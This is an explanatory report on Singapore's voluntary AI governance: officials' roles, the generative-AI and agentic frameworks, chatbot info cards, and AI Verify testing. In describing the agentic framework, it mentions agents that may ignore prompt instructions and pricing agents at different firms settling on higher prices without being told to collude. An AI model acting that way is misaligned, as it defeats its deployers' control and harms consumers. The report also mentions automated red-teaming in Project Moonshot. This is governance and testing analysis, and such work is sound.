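# Chng Kai Fong and Singapore's pro-innovation, practical model of AI governance

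## Chng Kai Fong's role and his public statements on AI governance

Chng Kai Fong has been permanent secretary of Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI), its most senior civil servant, since 1 April 2026. The ministry is responsible for most of the country's policy on artificial intelligence. Singapore has no equivalent of the European Union's AI Act, a single statute that sets duties for AI systems across all sectors. The government relies instead on voluntary frameworks, testing tools, guidance from the regulators of particular industries, and some narrow statutes.

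For example, suppose a company uses software to rank job applicants. The EU's AI Act classes such software as high-risk and places duties on both the firm that builds it and the firm that uses it, with fines for a breach. In Singapore, the company can ignore the government's published guidance on AI without penalty. Data protection law still applies to the company, but it would apply equally if a clerk ranked the applicants in a spreadsheet.

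A general law gives regulators something to enforce against a company that won't cooperate, but legislators have to settle definitions and risk classes in advance, and amending a statute is slow. Officials can rewrite guidance much faster, but the companies that most need it may be the least inclined to read it. In the Istana's *Transcript of speech by President at the Asia Tech x Singapore*, Singapore's President said that regulating AI across the board would be very hard and that acting sector by sector was more practical.

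Singapore's approach is also not entirely voluntary. The Tech for Good Institute's *Assurance as Infrastructure* says that Singapore "regulates the harm wherever it arises", so targeted statutes cover scams and election deepfakes whatever technology is used. It also notes that firms in some regulated, procurement or contractual settings must demonstrate how they have tested their AI systems. Testing can therefore be a condition of winning a particular customer even where no general law requires it.

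Chng now heads the ministry at the centre of this system, but ministers and other officials have given most of the public explanations of it. This section therefore separates his own statements from what can be inferred from his position.

### Career and offices

Chng came to AI policy from investment promotion. He became principal private secretary to then Prime Minister Lee Hsien Loong in 2014. He took over as managing director of the Economic Development Board (EDB), the agency that works to attract foreign companies, on 1 October 2017, according to Ecosperity's short biography *Chng Kai Fong*. The Public Service Division lists his later posts in two notices on senior civil service appointments, *Retirement and Appointment of Head of Civil Service and Permanent Secretaries Changes* (2026) and *New Permanent Secretary Appointment and Changes In Permanent Secretary Appointments* (2025).

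| From | Post |
|---|---|
| 2017 | Managing Director, EDB |
| 2021 | Second Permanent Secretary, Smart Nation and Digital Government Group, Prime Minister's Office |
| 2022 | In addition, Second Permanent Secretary for Communications and Information, and for Cybersecurity |
| 2023 | Permanent Secretary (Development), Ministry of Communications and Information, with parallel digital government and cybersecurity posts |
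| July 2024 | Permanent Secretary (Information and Development), MDDI, the new name of the same ministry |
| 1 October 2025 | Permanent Secretary (Development), MDDI, with a parallel post for Smart Nation and cybersecurity |
| 1 April 2026 | Permanent Secretary (Digital Development and Information), Permanent Secretary (Smart Nation) and Permanent Secretary (Cybersecurity) |

Chng took over the Smart Nation portfolio from Augustin Lee in the autumn of 2025, under the Public Service Division's *Permanent Secretary Appointments* (2025). Smart Nation is the government's programme for using digital technology in public services and daily life.

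A Singapore ministry can have more than one permanent secretary, and a word in brackets in the title, such as "Development", shows which share of the work the holder has. Chng held such a share from 2023 until the end of March 2026, while Joseph Leong headed the ministry. The AI Verify Foundation, which develops Singapore's AI testing software with companies, dates from 2023. The Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI, the main voluntary guidance on systems that produce text and images, came out on 30 May 2024. Both appeared under Leong, so it is unclear how much credit Chng deserves. He was a senior official in the ministry by then and may well have worked on them, but the appointment notices do not show whether he did.

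He also sits on the boards of agencies that carry out the policy. He chairs the Government Technology Agency (GovTech), which builds the state's digital services, according to GovTech's *Our team*, updated on 19 October 2026. IMDA's *Our Board of Directors* lists him as deputy chairman of the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the agency under MDDI that writes the AI frameworks and develops the testing tools. However, the list uses the ministry's pre-July 2024 name and gives Lew Chuen Hong as chief executive, though his successor took over in November 2025, according to MDDI's *New Chief Executive Appointments in the Infocomm Media Development Authority* (2025). The list is therefore better evidence that Chng held the seat around 2024 than that he holds it now.

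Chng's most telling appointment may be as deputy chairman of the EDB, his old agency, a role he took on the same day he took over MDDI. EDB's *Board changes at the Singapore Economic Development Board* says the appointment is "to coordinate Singapore's AI efforts". He therefore heads the ministry that oversees AI guidance and helps direct the agency that recruits AI companies to Singapore. That should make it easier to keep the two policies consistent, but any conflict between them, such as over a safety requirement that a large investor dislikes, may have to be resolved within his own portfolio.

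### What a permanent secretary decides

Under Article 34 of Singapore's constitution, a permanent secretary supervises a ministry's departments, subject to the minister's general direction and control. In practice, Chng advises on policy, manages the people who develop it and sees that agencies carry it out. He cannot adopt a general AI law or rule one out. The cabinet would have to propose such a law and Parliament would have to pass it.

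On AI, too, ministers answer publicly for positions that Chng presumably helped prepare. In May 2026, two members of Parliament asked the Minister for Digital Development and Information about the danger that advanced AI models posed to banks and critical infrastructure (MDDI, 2026). The minister, Josephine Teo, signed the foreword to MDDI's *NAIS update*, the 2026 revision of the national AI strategy, which ties the strategy's priorities to the ambitions of a National AI Council. On 4 November 2026, Jasmin Lau, Senior Minister of State in the same ministry, told Parliament that the government was working with industry, regulators and foreign partners on safeguards for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf (AsiaOne, *Who answers for AI agents?*, 2026).

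Speaking to agency staff on 18 May 2026, Lau (2026), in *Opening Speech by Minister of State Jasmin Lau at GovTech Townhall*, also described a leadership in agreement "from myself, to PS Kai Fong, to CE Wei Boon", meaning from minister to permanent secretary to GovTech's chief executive, Goh Wei Boon. The agreement was about what GovTech should do and become, and can't easily be read as a statement about AI regulation.

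Below the minister, MDDI sets direction and IMDA does much of the detailed work on AI governance. MDDI covers the technology, cybersecurity and media sectors, as well as the government's own use of digital tools. IMDA is a statutory board, an agency with its own governing board and legal powers. The minister still has a good deal of control over it and, for instance, chose its chairman in 2024, Russell Tham of the state investment company Temasek, according to MDDI's *Appointment of New Chairman to the Infocomm Media Development Authority Board* (2024). In *From Labs to Policy* (2025), however, IMDA claims the leading role on AI governance and safety.

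IMDA, too, does more than write rules. ATxSG's *Ng Cher Pong*, a profile of the agency's chief executive, lists "economic developer" first among its four roles. IMDA therefore already combines promotion and oversight, at a level some way below Chng's.

Chng, as permanent secretary, is several officials removed from any particular AI document. MDDI's leadership list, updated on 4 November 2026, includes Foo Chi Hsia as second permanent secretary for digital development, He Ruimin as Government Chief AI Officer, and Pao Jia Yu as deputy secretary for development and AI. Denise Wong, assistant chief executive at IMDA, moderated ATxSG's *Building AI's Guardrails*, a panel on practical AI governance at the 2026 ATxSummit, the government-backed technology conference. Wong is a better starting point than Chng for anyone seeking an official who discusses the frameworks in public.

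Two of Chng's ministry colleagues have spoken at more length about how MDDI sees its job. In *Putting Our Feet to The Fire* (2025), an interview in the public service journal ETHOS, He Ruimin described the ministry's central AI team as "conveners and enablers". Andrea Phua, a director in the same team, recalled that when ChatGPT appeared, the team gave public officers a very short set of rules, including "don't compromise security", and encouraged them to experiment within those limits. The rules placed no duties on companies.

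Phua also told a story that bears on Chng's combined roles. When the team described its work with Google to junior policymakers, they first asked how it dealt with regulatory capture, the tendency of a regulator to end up serving the firms it oversees. Phua replied that an "us versus them mentality" draws the line between state and industry too sharply, and that companies were as willing to learn as officials were. That may be true of the people involved, but the reply includes no safeguard that would work if they were less well-intentioned.

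### Chng's own remarks

Chng's fullest comments on AI date from his time at the EDB. In an undated interview with The Worldfolio, a publication that profiles national economies, he argued that since every country now had an AI strategy, a government had to be "very sharp and specific" about where its advantage lay. He gave health care as an example, saying that Singapore had electronic medical records and clean data, so developers could "actually test AI models" there and quickly learn how well they worked. He cited Discovery AI, a system at the National University Health System that gathers patient data to support clinical decisions.

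Chng was telling foreign investors why Singapore was a good place to develop products, and the test he had in mind was whether a model proves useful in a hospital. He didn't mention testing in the governance sense, where a developer has to show that a system is safe or fair, so the context doesn't really support reading this as an early case for governing AI through testing. His answer to why multinationals should come to Singapore may be more relevant. He put the rule of law first and gave the example of a 30-year lease that the state would honour whatever happened. That kind of predictability can support either side of the argument about AI, since a company may prefer light guidance or a statute that officials can't revise at short notice.

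HCLI, a leadership institute, published two videos on innovation and entrepreneurship on 24 July and 25 September 2019: *Chng Kai Fong on EDB’s Vision for an Innovation-Led Economy in Singapore* and *Chng Kai Fong on Singapore as an Attractive Place for Startups*. Their descriptions do not mention AI.

His statements as head of MDDI come from a single day, 20 May 2026. Ofonagoro's *OpenAI Bets S$300M on Singapore as Its Asian Applied AI Hub* reports that the ministry signed agreements with OpenAI and Google on the opening day of ATxSummit. OpenAI committed more than S$300 million and promised a laboratory in Singapore, its first outside the United States, which is to grow to more than 200 technical roles. A photograph in The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits $300m to boost AI skills* shows Chng at the signing with Teo.

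In MDDI's *Singapore signs first Memorandum of Understanding with OpenAI* (2026), Chng called Singapore's response to AI "deliberate" and described it as "growing new sectors, anchoring global frontier companies here, and equipping our people". He also mentioned business adoption and good jobs for Singaporeans. In MDDI's *Google and Singapore Expand Partnership to Accelerate AI Impact* (2026), he called bringing the most advanced AI into public services and businesses "central to Singapore's AI ambitions" and said the partnership would let the government "deploy it at scale".

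Neither quotation mentions risk, safety or rules. The Google release covers safety elsewhere, describing a joint trial in which Google, GovTech, IMDA and the Cyber Security Agency studied AI agents that operate a computer, and a project on safety tests for several languages. Those passages are the ministry's and Google's text and are not attributed to Chng. The omission probably means little, because both documents were meant to announce investment and cooperation. Still, the two quotations are his clearest statements on AI since he took over the ministry, and they are about adoption.

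Chng may have said more about AI governance in July 2025, when he was the guest speaker at a dinner of the Institute of Policy Studies, a think tank within the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy. According to the invitation, he would share his perspectives on MDDI's part in digital transformation and how its efforts help to "foster societal trust". No text or report of the talk has turned up, nor has any public remark by Chng on the generative AI framework, AI Verify or whether Singapore should have a general AI law.

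Since April 2026 Chng has been the senior official responsible for carrying out Singapore's approach to AI governance, and he presumably advises ministers on whether to change it. His appointment at the EDB is strong evidence that the government wants AI policy and investment policy to be coordinated. But a permanent secretary carries out the government's policy whether or not he would have chosen it, so we can't infer from his office whether Chng prefers guidance to legislation, or what sort of failure would change his mind. His career in investment promotion doesn't settle the matter either, particularly since he also runs cybersecurity, where Singapore does legislate.

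The explicit arguments for the model come from people other than Chng. Teo warned, in remarks republished by EDB, that by making rules without understanding the technology "we are putting ourselves in a very difficult position". Tan (2025), another minister in the same ministry, used the phrase "sensible guardrails" in *Opening Address by SMS Tan Kiat How at Tech Week Singapore 2025*. An EDB article on the views of one of its officials, Chan Ih-Ming, describes Singapore's stance on AI regulation as "pragmatic". Chng may agree with all three, but no statement of his saying so has been found.

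## The voluntary frameworks for generative AI and AI agents

On 23 January 2019, IMDA and the Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) published the first Model AI Governance Framework, voluntary guidance for companies in any sector. It covered what officials now call traditional AI, models that use past data to make predictions such as credit scores. IMDA's *About Artificial Intelligence* lists the framework's four areas: a company's internal governance, how involved people should be in decisions, the management of data and models, and communication with customers. The PDPC released a second edition on 21 January 2020, which added points such as robustness and reproducibility.

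Generative AI brought problems that the earlier text had not covered, including invented facts and copyright infringement. IMDA, the AI Verify Foundation and the company Aicadium discussed them in a paper in June 2023. IMDA and the foundation published a draft framework for international comment on 16 January 2024 and the final text, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI*, on 30 May. Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI gave feedback, as did trade bodies for film studios and record companies.

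The final text has nine parts, which IMDA calls dimensions. Some of the advice is for companies that build or use AI, and much of the rest is for governments. The AI Verify Foundation describes the framework as a "first step" towards more detailed guidelines, and only a few parts of it contain a compliance checklist.

### Accountability

An insurer's claims chatbot might run on one company's model and another company's cloud. If the chatbot wrongly tells a customer that a policy covers flooding, all three firms contributed to the answer, but none had full control over it.

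The framework addresses this by dividing responsibility before release, according to how much control each firm has. The precedent is cloud computing, where Amazon, Google and Microsoft publish "shared responsibility" schemes in which the provider secures the underlying infrastructure and the customer secures whatever it runs on top. In the insurer's case, the cloud company might be responsible for protecting the servers, the developer for the model's training and general safeguards, and the insurer for the policy documents the chatbot draws on and the promises it may make.

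However, the 2024 text contains no such division of tasks. IMDA and the foundation want model developers to lead in drawing one up, since developers know their models best, and they acknowledge in a footnote that the details "will need to be worked out gradually". The one firm instruction is that deployers, the companies that offer an application to users, should get models whose trained parameters anyone can download from reputable platforms, to reduce the risk of a tampered copy.

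Developers know their models best, but they also have a reason to assign themselves the smaller share of responsibility. An insurer buying from one of the largest AI companies may have little power to object, and the framework provides no remedy.

The text describes several possible ways to compensate for harm that has already happened. Adobe, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had begun to cover some risks for their customers, such as copyright claims by third parties. That helps a business sued over its chatbot's output, but not the policyholder with the flooded house. IMDA and the foundation also suggest that governments update liability law, citing two European directives, and study no-fault insurance, which pays out regardless of who is to blame.

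Singapore was still studying the question two years later. Cai Yinzhou, a member of Parliament, asked whether the government was considering strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, for harm that occurs despite reasonable precautions. MDDI (2026) replied on 7 May that courts could apply existing tort and contract laws, and that it would keep consulting on whether those laws had gaps. So the policyholder would have to bring an ordinary legal claim.

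### Incident reporting

The advice on incidents is most concrete about flaws that have not yet harmed anyone. It comes from software security, where companies invite outside researchers to look for weaknesses, sometimes for a reward. The researcher reports a flaw privately, and the company typically has 90 days to fix it before publishing it and crediting the researcher. An AI developer could adopt this procedure without waiting for further guidance.

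The company should have an internal process for reporting and fixing incidents. It might also notify the public and the government, depending on how severe the incident is and how far AI was involved. IMDA and the foundation call the definition of a severe incident "key" but don't give one. They also set no deadline for reports and name no Singapore body to receive them. They suggest that companies share information about incidents through a trusted industry centre, as cybersecurity teams do, and report to the authorities where the law requires it.

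For comparison, the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, such as a death or serious damage to health, within 15 days of becoming aware of them.

A voluntary approach is probably weakest for incident reporting. A company that reports its own failure bears the embarrassment, while much of the benefit goes to competitors and the public. Software companies have a stronger reason to cooperate over security flaws, because the researcher who found one can usually publish it anyway. A company faces no such pressure when only it knows about an incident.

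People affected by AI can complain to existing authorities. In a November reply, MCI (2023), as the ministry was then called, directed reports of employment discrimination to the Ministry of Manpower or a fair-employment body, and complaints about banks and insurers to the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the financial regulator. This is convenient for the person complaining, but if the same model failed at a bank and a recruitment firm, it's not clear that anyone would connect the two cases.

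### The other seven dimensions

| Dimension | What the text asks, and of whom | Practice or direction |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Regulators should explain how privacy law applies to training; developers should clean and label data consistently | Practice on data quality; on copyright, only a call for dialogue |
| Trusted development and deployment | Developers and deployers should assess risks, filter harmful output and disclose their safety measures | Mostly practice, though industry has yet to agree on a baseline |
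| Testing and assurance | Companies should use outside testers; governments and standards bodies should develop common methods and accreditation | Mostly direction |
| Security | Developers should build in security at every stage and filter malicious prompts | Some practice; new forensic tools are for later |
| Content provenance | Publishers and policymakers should support watermarks and records of where content came from | Direction |
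| Safety and alignment research | Governments, companies and research institutes should invest more and coordinate across borders | Direction |
| AI for the public good | Governments and companies should widen access, train workers and track energy use | Direction |

Trusted development and deployment is the most usable of these. Its proposed "food label" for a model has seven items: the data used, the training infrastructure, evaluation results, safety measures, known risks, intended use, and how the company protects user data. The text also acknowledges that common tests "still fall far short" of a robust assessment of safety.

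IMDA and the foundation are similarly frank about the limits of provenance tools. People can remove the labels from an image, and only the company that added a watermark can read it. They conclude that technical solutions "will likely have to be complemented by enforcement mechanisms", which the document does not include.

Officials have since followed up on some of the directions. In July 2026 the PDPC issued guidelines on personal data in generative AI. Techgoondu's *Singapore sets AI-specific privacy guidelines but avoids prescribed rules* (2026) reports that organisations will need to tell consumers explicitly when they use personal data to train or improve such systems, but can choose how. GovInsider's *More disclosure, more opportunity* describes the guidelines as advisory, although the data protection law behind them is binding. In October IMDA announced an accreditation scheme for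 AI testing firms, according to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026). The framework had suggested one more than two years earlier.

### The framework for AI agents

An AI agent can change a database or make a payment, so its mistakes can do damage before anyone reads its output. In October, MDDI (2025) told Parliament that many of the risks were extensions of existing ones and that it was reviewing how to adapt its frameworks. IMDA released a separate framework for agents on 22 January 2026 (Mondaq, *Singapore's Agentic AI Framework*) at the World Economic Forum in Davos (Rahmat Lim & Partners, *Singapore launches new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*).

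IMDA published the current version, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), on 20 May, the day the ministry signed its agreements with OpenAI and Google. It draws on feedback from more than 60 companies and is meant for organisations that deploy agents. It is much more practical than the 2024 text. Its four parts cover limiting risks in advance, keeping people accountable, applying technical controls, and helping users act responsibly.

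An organisation should first consider what an agent can do and how much it decides for itself. IMDA recommends giving the agent only the tools and data it needs, and enforcing these limits through access controls. Prompt instructions are weaker because the agent may ignore them.

Dayos, a Singapore-based automation company, contributed an example from its own IT helpdesk. It scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether the mistake could be undone, and whether human review was realistic. Its AI agent handles about 60% of requests alone, such as password resets, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. Dayos says it saves $121,000 a year in software licences. The case study gives no error rates, so it shows how a company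 can apply the advice but not whether the advice reduces harm.

IMDA says that an organisation deploying agents remains accountable for what they do. The organisation should set out obligations on security, performance and data protection in its contracts with suppliers, and ask for features such as logs of the agent's actions. If a supplier can't provide these, the organisation should consider another product or restrict the agent's access to sensitive data. This guidance helps our insurer more than the 2024 text did, though the insurer still has to get suppliers to agree to those terms.

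Under the framework, people should approve high-stakes or irreversible actions. But reviewers tend to stop checking a system after seeing it work well many times, so the May update added two warning signs, which are that reviewers rarely overrule the agent or respond very quickly. Neither is conclusive. A reliable agent, for example, would also rarely be overruled. The update also covered risks that arise when several agents interact, such as pricing agents at different companies settling on higher prices without being told to collude.

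### The chatbot information card

On 20 July 2026, Josephine Teo, the minister, launched IMDA's *Transparency Guidelines for Generative AI Chatbots*, which extend the method to consumers. Under the guidelines, an organisation offering a chatbot should publish an "info card", a single plain-language page that explains what the chatbot can be used for, how reliable and safe it is, what happens to users' data, and how users can report problems.

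At a minimum, the card should have one substantive statement on each question, and new users should see a short safety statement with a link to the card. A warning that the chatbot makes factual errors and that users should check important answers would count as substantive, but a general assurance such as "We take safety seriously" would not.

The card is easier for ordinary people to read than the 2024 model label, but it may be harder to check. Deployers can describe their safety testing in words without publishing scores, and they don't have to vouch for a model provider's internal tests. Two companies could both truthfully say they had tested how their chatbots respond to talk of self-harm, even if their results were very different.

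The question on reporting problems partly fills the earlier gap on incidents. But the reports go to the company, and IMDA doesn't ask the company to pass them to the government or publish how many it receives.

### Why companies might follow the guidance

Companies may want to reassure their customers. In IMDA's undated collection *Quotes from organisations about Singapore's approach to AI governance*, the health company Omada Health said the original framework had helped it explain itself to clients and build trust. Callsign, which verifies users' identities, called it an additional reassurance for customers but said it had already developed its own processes. These statements are weak evidence that the framework changed what companies do, especially because the government selected them for publication.

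Regulators can also adopt ideas from the voluntary frameworks. MCI (2024) told Parliament that MAS's principles for financial firms aligned closely with the national frameworks. Compliance Week's *Singapore regulator tells financial firms to tighten AI oversight* (2026) reports that MAS has since issued AI risk guidelines, whose expectations firms must meet by 7 October 2027. A bank has good reason to take voluntary guidance seriously if its supervisor may later ask about the same subjects.

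Contracts can also make parts of the guidance binding. A company that follows the agent framework will ask its suppliers for logs and security commitments, and suppliers that agree are then bound to provide them. Public agencies could do the same with their suppliers, but the 2024 framework does not make compliance a condition of government contracts.

The framework is less closely tied to grants. IMDA has helped more than 200 small and medium-sized businesses try generative AI through two programmes, with grants for close to 30 approved products. IMDA's description of the programmes includes no requirement that suppliers follow the framework, though the government could impose one.

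There appears to be no published count of companies that follow the 2024 framework. The best evidence of uptake concerns its predecessor. IMDA published two volumes of case studies from organisations including DBS, HSBC, Visa, Google and Microsoft, and more than 60 organisations contributed to a self-assessment guide. DBS, for example, has its own rules on responsible data use and rates risks by probability and severity. The organisations are mostly large and have compliance staff, so we can't infer from the cases what a typical company does.

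Survey evidence on the use of IMDA's frameworks is thin. EY (2025) found that 43% of executives in Singapore said they were actively investing in governance frameworks for emerging AI, compared with 50% worldwide. But the survey had only 30 respondents in Singapore, according to SecurityBrief Asia, so the 43% represents about 13 people. It also covered governance frameworks in general, not IMDA's specifically.

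The information card may provide a better test. Google, Meta, DBS, OCBC, Singapore Airlines and the health technology agency Synapxe told IMDA that they intended to use the guidelines "as a reference" over the next 12 months, according to Xinhua's *Singapore encourages AI chatbot providers to display plain-language "info cards"* (2026). The Straits Times' *New transparency guidelines for GenAI chatbots* said they would roll out their own cards, but the wording Xinhua attributes to IMDA is the safer guide to what they promised. Character.AI and Replika, IMDA's two examples of companionship chatbots, were not among the firms named, although emotional dependence is a particular concern with such products.

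### The objection that companies can ignore it

Members of Parliament have repeatedly asked what happens if companies ignore the guidance. In February, Cai asked how the ministry would audit AI models for compliance with the framework. The ministry described no audit and said testing standards were still developing (MDDI, 2026). It had told Parliament in November 2023 that technical standards were at an early stage.

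On 6 May, Sylvia Lim asked what would trigger a move from the voluntary agent framework to enforceable standards in high-risk sectors. MDDI (2026) said that uses and safeguards were still evolving and that it would adjust the framework as necessary, but did not name a trigger.

MDDI (2026) gave the fullest reply on 7 July, saying that the need for regulation depended on how organisations deploy a technology, the harm it may cause and whether existing measures work. It said that guidelines might not be meant for compliance "at the outset", but that they give regulators feedback for later policy. The government would act where existing measures were inadequate and it could design a suitable response, as it had with election deepfakes. In August, when Cai asked about mandatory rules for agents, MDDI (2026) referred to the July reply. None of these ministry answers quotes Chng.

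This is a reasonable argument for waiting in some areas, since a regulator can't fairly punish a company for failing a safety test if experts don't agree on what the test should be. But it is a much weaker argument against requiring companies to report a death or publish an information card, because neither depends on mature testing standards.

Experience in the United States also suggests that companies keep voluntary promises unevenly. EA Crux Project's *Voluntary Industry Commitments* summarises research that scored AI companies on commitments they had made to the US government. The average score was 53%, and scores ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. Those companies had made public promises, whereas Singapore's framework has no signatories to hold to account.

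Teo said that Singapore might start with a voluntary scheme for information labels and assess how well it worked before deciding on mandatory steps, Indiplomacy reported. In September, Cassandra Lee asked whether the government was considering compulsory disclosure for sensitive uses, such as those involving health care or children. MDDI (2026) referred to the factors it had listed in July, but did not say how low voluntary uptake would have to be for it to make the cards compulsory.

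## How AI Verify and its foundation test AI systems

Singapore asks companies to test their AI systems under its voluntary frameworks, and AI Verify is the government's main tool for this testing. It consists of a checklist and free software. IMDA and the PDPC released a trial version on 25 May 2022 and published the code for anyone to use or change on 7 June 2023, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework*. The original software handles models that sort or score, such as one that predicts whether a borrower will default. Tests for chatbots and other generative systems came later and work differently.

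### The checklist

AI Verify covers 11 principles: transparency, explainability, reproducibility, safety, security, robustness, fairness, data governance, accountability, human oversight, and the good of society and the environment. For each one, the framework sets out the outcomes a company should aim for, the steps to reach them, and the evidence it should keep. Under transparency, for example, a company should tell users which factors led to a decision, and it might keep a copy of that message as evidence.

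The company answers each check with "yes", "no" or "not applicable". The 2023 version had 85 checks. The foundation extended it to generative AI in May 2025, and the current version has 106 checks, including 17 on safety but only one on explainability.

A "yes" means the company has documents showing it took the step. That is useful to an auditor, but it doesn't show that the step worked. For example, a lender can have a written policy on bias and still have a biased model.

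### The technical tests and the report

The software tests only fairness, explainability and robustness. A company loads its model, a set of test cases and the correct answers, and the software compares the model's inputs with its outputs. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Sample Report* (2023) shows the result for a mock credit-risk model at a fictional company.

The explainability test uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among players, to estimate how much each input contributed to the model's predictions. The mock model relied on eight inputs, including income, gender and race. The text beside the chart includes advice on whether the company should share this list with stakeholders, but nothing about a lender's use of race.

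To test robustness, the software alters the test cases in ways meant to change the model's predictions. This cut the mock model's accuracy from 50% to 26%. The report calls the drop large and suggests adding noise to the training data. The fairness test compares the model's errors across groups, such as men and women.

The summary page records that three out of three tests were "successfully run", even for this rather poor model, but this means only that the software finished. Officials explained in ISO/IEC JTC 1's *Singapore’s Approach to AI Governance*, a set of slides from late 2023, that AI Verify has no pass mark and does not certify systems. The Future of Privacy Forum's *AI Verify*, an analysis of the 2022 version, adds that the tool does not define ethical standards or guarantee that a system is safe or unbiased. IMDA left out thresholds because the technology was changing quickly,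 and intended to develop some later.

Companies normally run the tests themselves, on their own computers, so the government doesn't see the model or the data. They can also hire an outside tester. AI Verify is voluntary, and a company can share its report with customers or a regulator, or keep it private even if the results are bad. The foundation recognises a report only if the toolkit generated it and no one modified it.

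### A fairness example

Suppose a bank uses a model to approve loans and tests the model on past applicants whose repayment records the bank has. All the figures in this example are invented.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Creditworthy applicants | 200 | 100 |
| Creditworthy applicants refused | 20 (10%) | 25 (25%) |
| Creditworthy applicants approved | 180 | 75 |
| Approved applicants who would default | 12 | 5 |
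| Defaulters as a share of all approved | 6.25% | 6.25% |

The gap in wrongful refusals is 25% − 10% = 15 percentage points. A creditworthy person in group B is 25% ÷ 10% = 2.5 times as likely to be refused as one in the other group.

If the bank treats approval as the positive outcome, a wrongful refusal is a false negative. The software would draw bars at 0.10 and 0.25 and report a "parity" of 0.15, where zero means the groups are equal. The AI Verify Foundation's *Fairness Metrics Toolbox for Classification* doesn't list the ratio of 2.5 among its outputs. It does list "disparate impact", but that normally compares overall approval rates, not wrongful refusal rates.

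Before running the test, the bank has to choose which groups to compare and which measure of fairness to use. A decision tree in the software helps with the measure, but that choice can change the result completely. The bank's model looks quite unfair on one measure but perfectly fair on the false discovery rate, which is the share of approved applicants who default. That rate is 6.25% in both groups, so the software reports a parity of zero.

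Both measures are legitimate. The false discovery rate shows whether approvals are equally reliable in both groups, while the false negative rate shows whether people who would repay have the same chance of getting a loan in either group. The toolkit can print every measure, so anyone relying on a report should probably ask for the full set.

The bank must then decide whether a 15-point gap is too large. In the sample report, the foundation recommends no further action if the company considers a gap negligible and acceptable. Otherwise it suggests reviewing the data, changing the model or adjusting the model's decisions afterwards. The software gives one figure per group without a margin of error. With samples of this size, the true gap could plausibly be from about 6 to 24 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

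To match group A's rate, the bank would have to approve 15 more of the 25 creditworthy people it refused in group B. If it did so by lowering its approval standard, it would probably also approve more people who default. AI Verify can't determine how many more defaults the bank should accept.

### Who controls the foundation

The AI Verify Foundation maintains the tools. According to its *About the Foundation*, it is a not-for-profit company wholly owned by IMDA. Chng is listed as deputy chairman of IMDA's board, which connects him indirectly to the foundation, but no remarks by him about it have been found.

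The foundation had about 200 member organisations by the middle of 2025. A small group of "premier members" has most of the influence. Rajah & Tann's *Singapore Launches the AI Verify Foundation* (2023) lists the first seven as Aicadium, Google, IBM, IMDA, Microsoft, Red Hat and Salesforce. State-owned Temasek owns Aicadium, and IBM owns Red Hat.

Under the AI Verify Foundation's membership charter, each premier member appoints one representative to a governing committee, which advises on strategy and sets the direction of product development. Decisions need a majority of votes, and the proceedings are confidential unless the committee decides otherwise. Based on the founding list of premier members, American technology companies would have five of the seven votes.

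Companies that sell AI models have an obvious conflict of interest when they help decide which tests the foundation builds, because they may prefer tests that their products pass. Some members might also profit from demand for testing. In IMDA's *What the Premier Members of AI Verify Foundation have to say*, for example, Aicadium said it was committed to developing "third party AI test lab capabilities".

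The foundation doesn't seem to have answered this objection directly, but its rules and official statements suggest a reply. Premier members have no rights under company law, so IMDA keeps ultimate control. The code is open, so outsiders can inspect it or write their own tests. Officials also argued in the 2023 slides that developers and research labs had most of the ability to evaluate advanced models, which makes it hard to build good tests without them.

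Open code protects well against a rigged test, since a researcher could find the flaw. It helps much less if the committee never commissions an awkward test, and confidential meetings make that difficult to detect. IMDA's ownership limits the companies' power, but IMDA also promotes the industry. There's no evidence that a member has blocked or weakened a test. The foundation's independence would be easier to judge if it published the committee's minutes and a breakdown of its funding, which does not appear to be public.

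### From scoring models to chatbots

The original toolkit could not test large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. A chatbot can answer the same question in thousands of ways, many of them acceptable, while a loan model gives one of two answers, which the bank can check against repayment records. In October 2023, officials published a catalogue of existing LLM tests and opened a "sandbox" where companies could develop new ones together. In one project, IMDA and the AI company Anthropic looked for culturally offensive output.

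The foundation then built Project Moonshot, a separate open-source toolkit for applications based on LLMs. According to the AI Verify Foundation (2024), it tests applications with benchmarks and automated red-teaming, and produces a standard report. Benchmarks are fixed sets of prompts with a method for scoring the answers. Automated red-teaming uses software to generate hostile prompts that might provoke an answer the application should not give.

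### The Global AI Assurance Pilot

In February 2025 the foundation and IMDA began a trial on real products with 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI and 16 specialist testing firms, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025). About half of the 33 were based in Singapore. Each application had to be live or intended for release, and its tester could not have built or deployed it.

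Twelve of the applications were for staff and five were for customers or the public. Most summarised documents, answered questions from a company's own files or extracted data. The applications included Changi Airport's concierge chatbot, a tool for screening job candidates, and a Standard Chartered system that drafted emails to wealthy clients. Only three used an LLM to direct an agent's work.

Each pair chose the risks that mattered most, a way to measure them, test data, and a method for judging the answers. Accuracy was the most common concern. Testers generally wrote their own test cases, because public benchmarks couldn't show whether, for instance, a bank's chatbot described the bank's policies correctly. Most used a second LLM to judge answers at scale and had people check a sample of its judgements.

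At Changi General Hospital, for example, the testing firm Softserve tested an application that read patients' medical reports and recommended follow-up care. Softserve compared the application's final recommendations with a doctor's. It also checked whether the application had extracted the right facts, and whether those facts led to the same recommendation under the standard medical guideline. These extra checks let the hospital tell whether an error came from misreading the report or from misapplying the guideline.

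The pilot's main findings were about how to test:

- Thirteen of the 17 pairs struggled to find or create suitable test data.
- Checking intermediate steps helped to locate faults, and the foundation considers it a necessity for agents.
- LLM judges were useful but needed careful instructions and regular comparison with human judgement.
- Human experts were needed at every stage, and organisations tended to underestimate how much of their time it would take.

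IMDA and the foundation chose not to see the test results, which probably made companies more willing to take part. But it also means we can't learn from the pilot how often the applications failed, or whether testing made them safer.

The tests were also small. Many took 50 to 100 hours of work in total, and most testers used a few hundred cases. If an application passes 300 randomly chosen cases without a failure, we can be about 95% confident that it fails less than 1% of the time. For a service with a million conversations a year, that could still mean thousands of failures.

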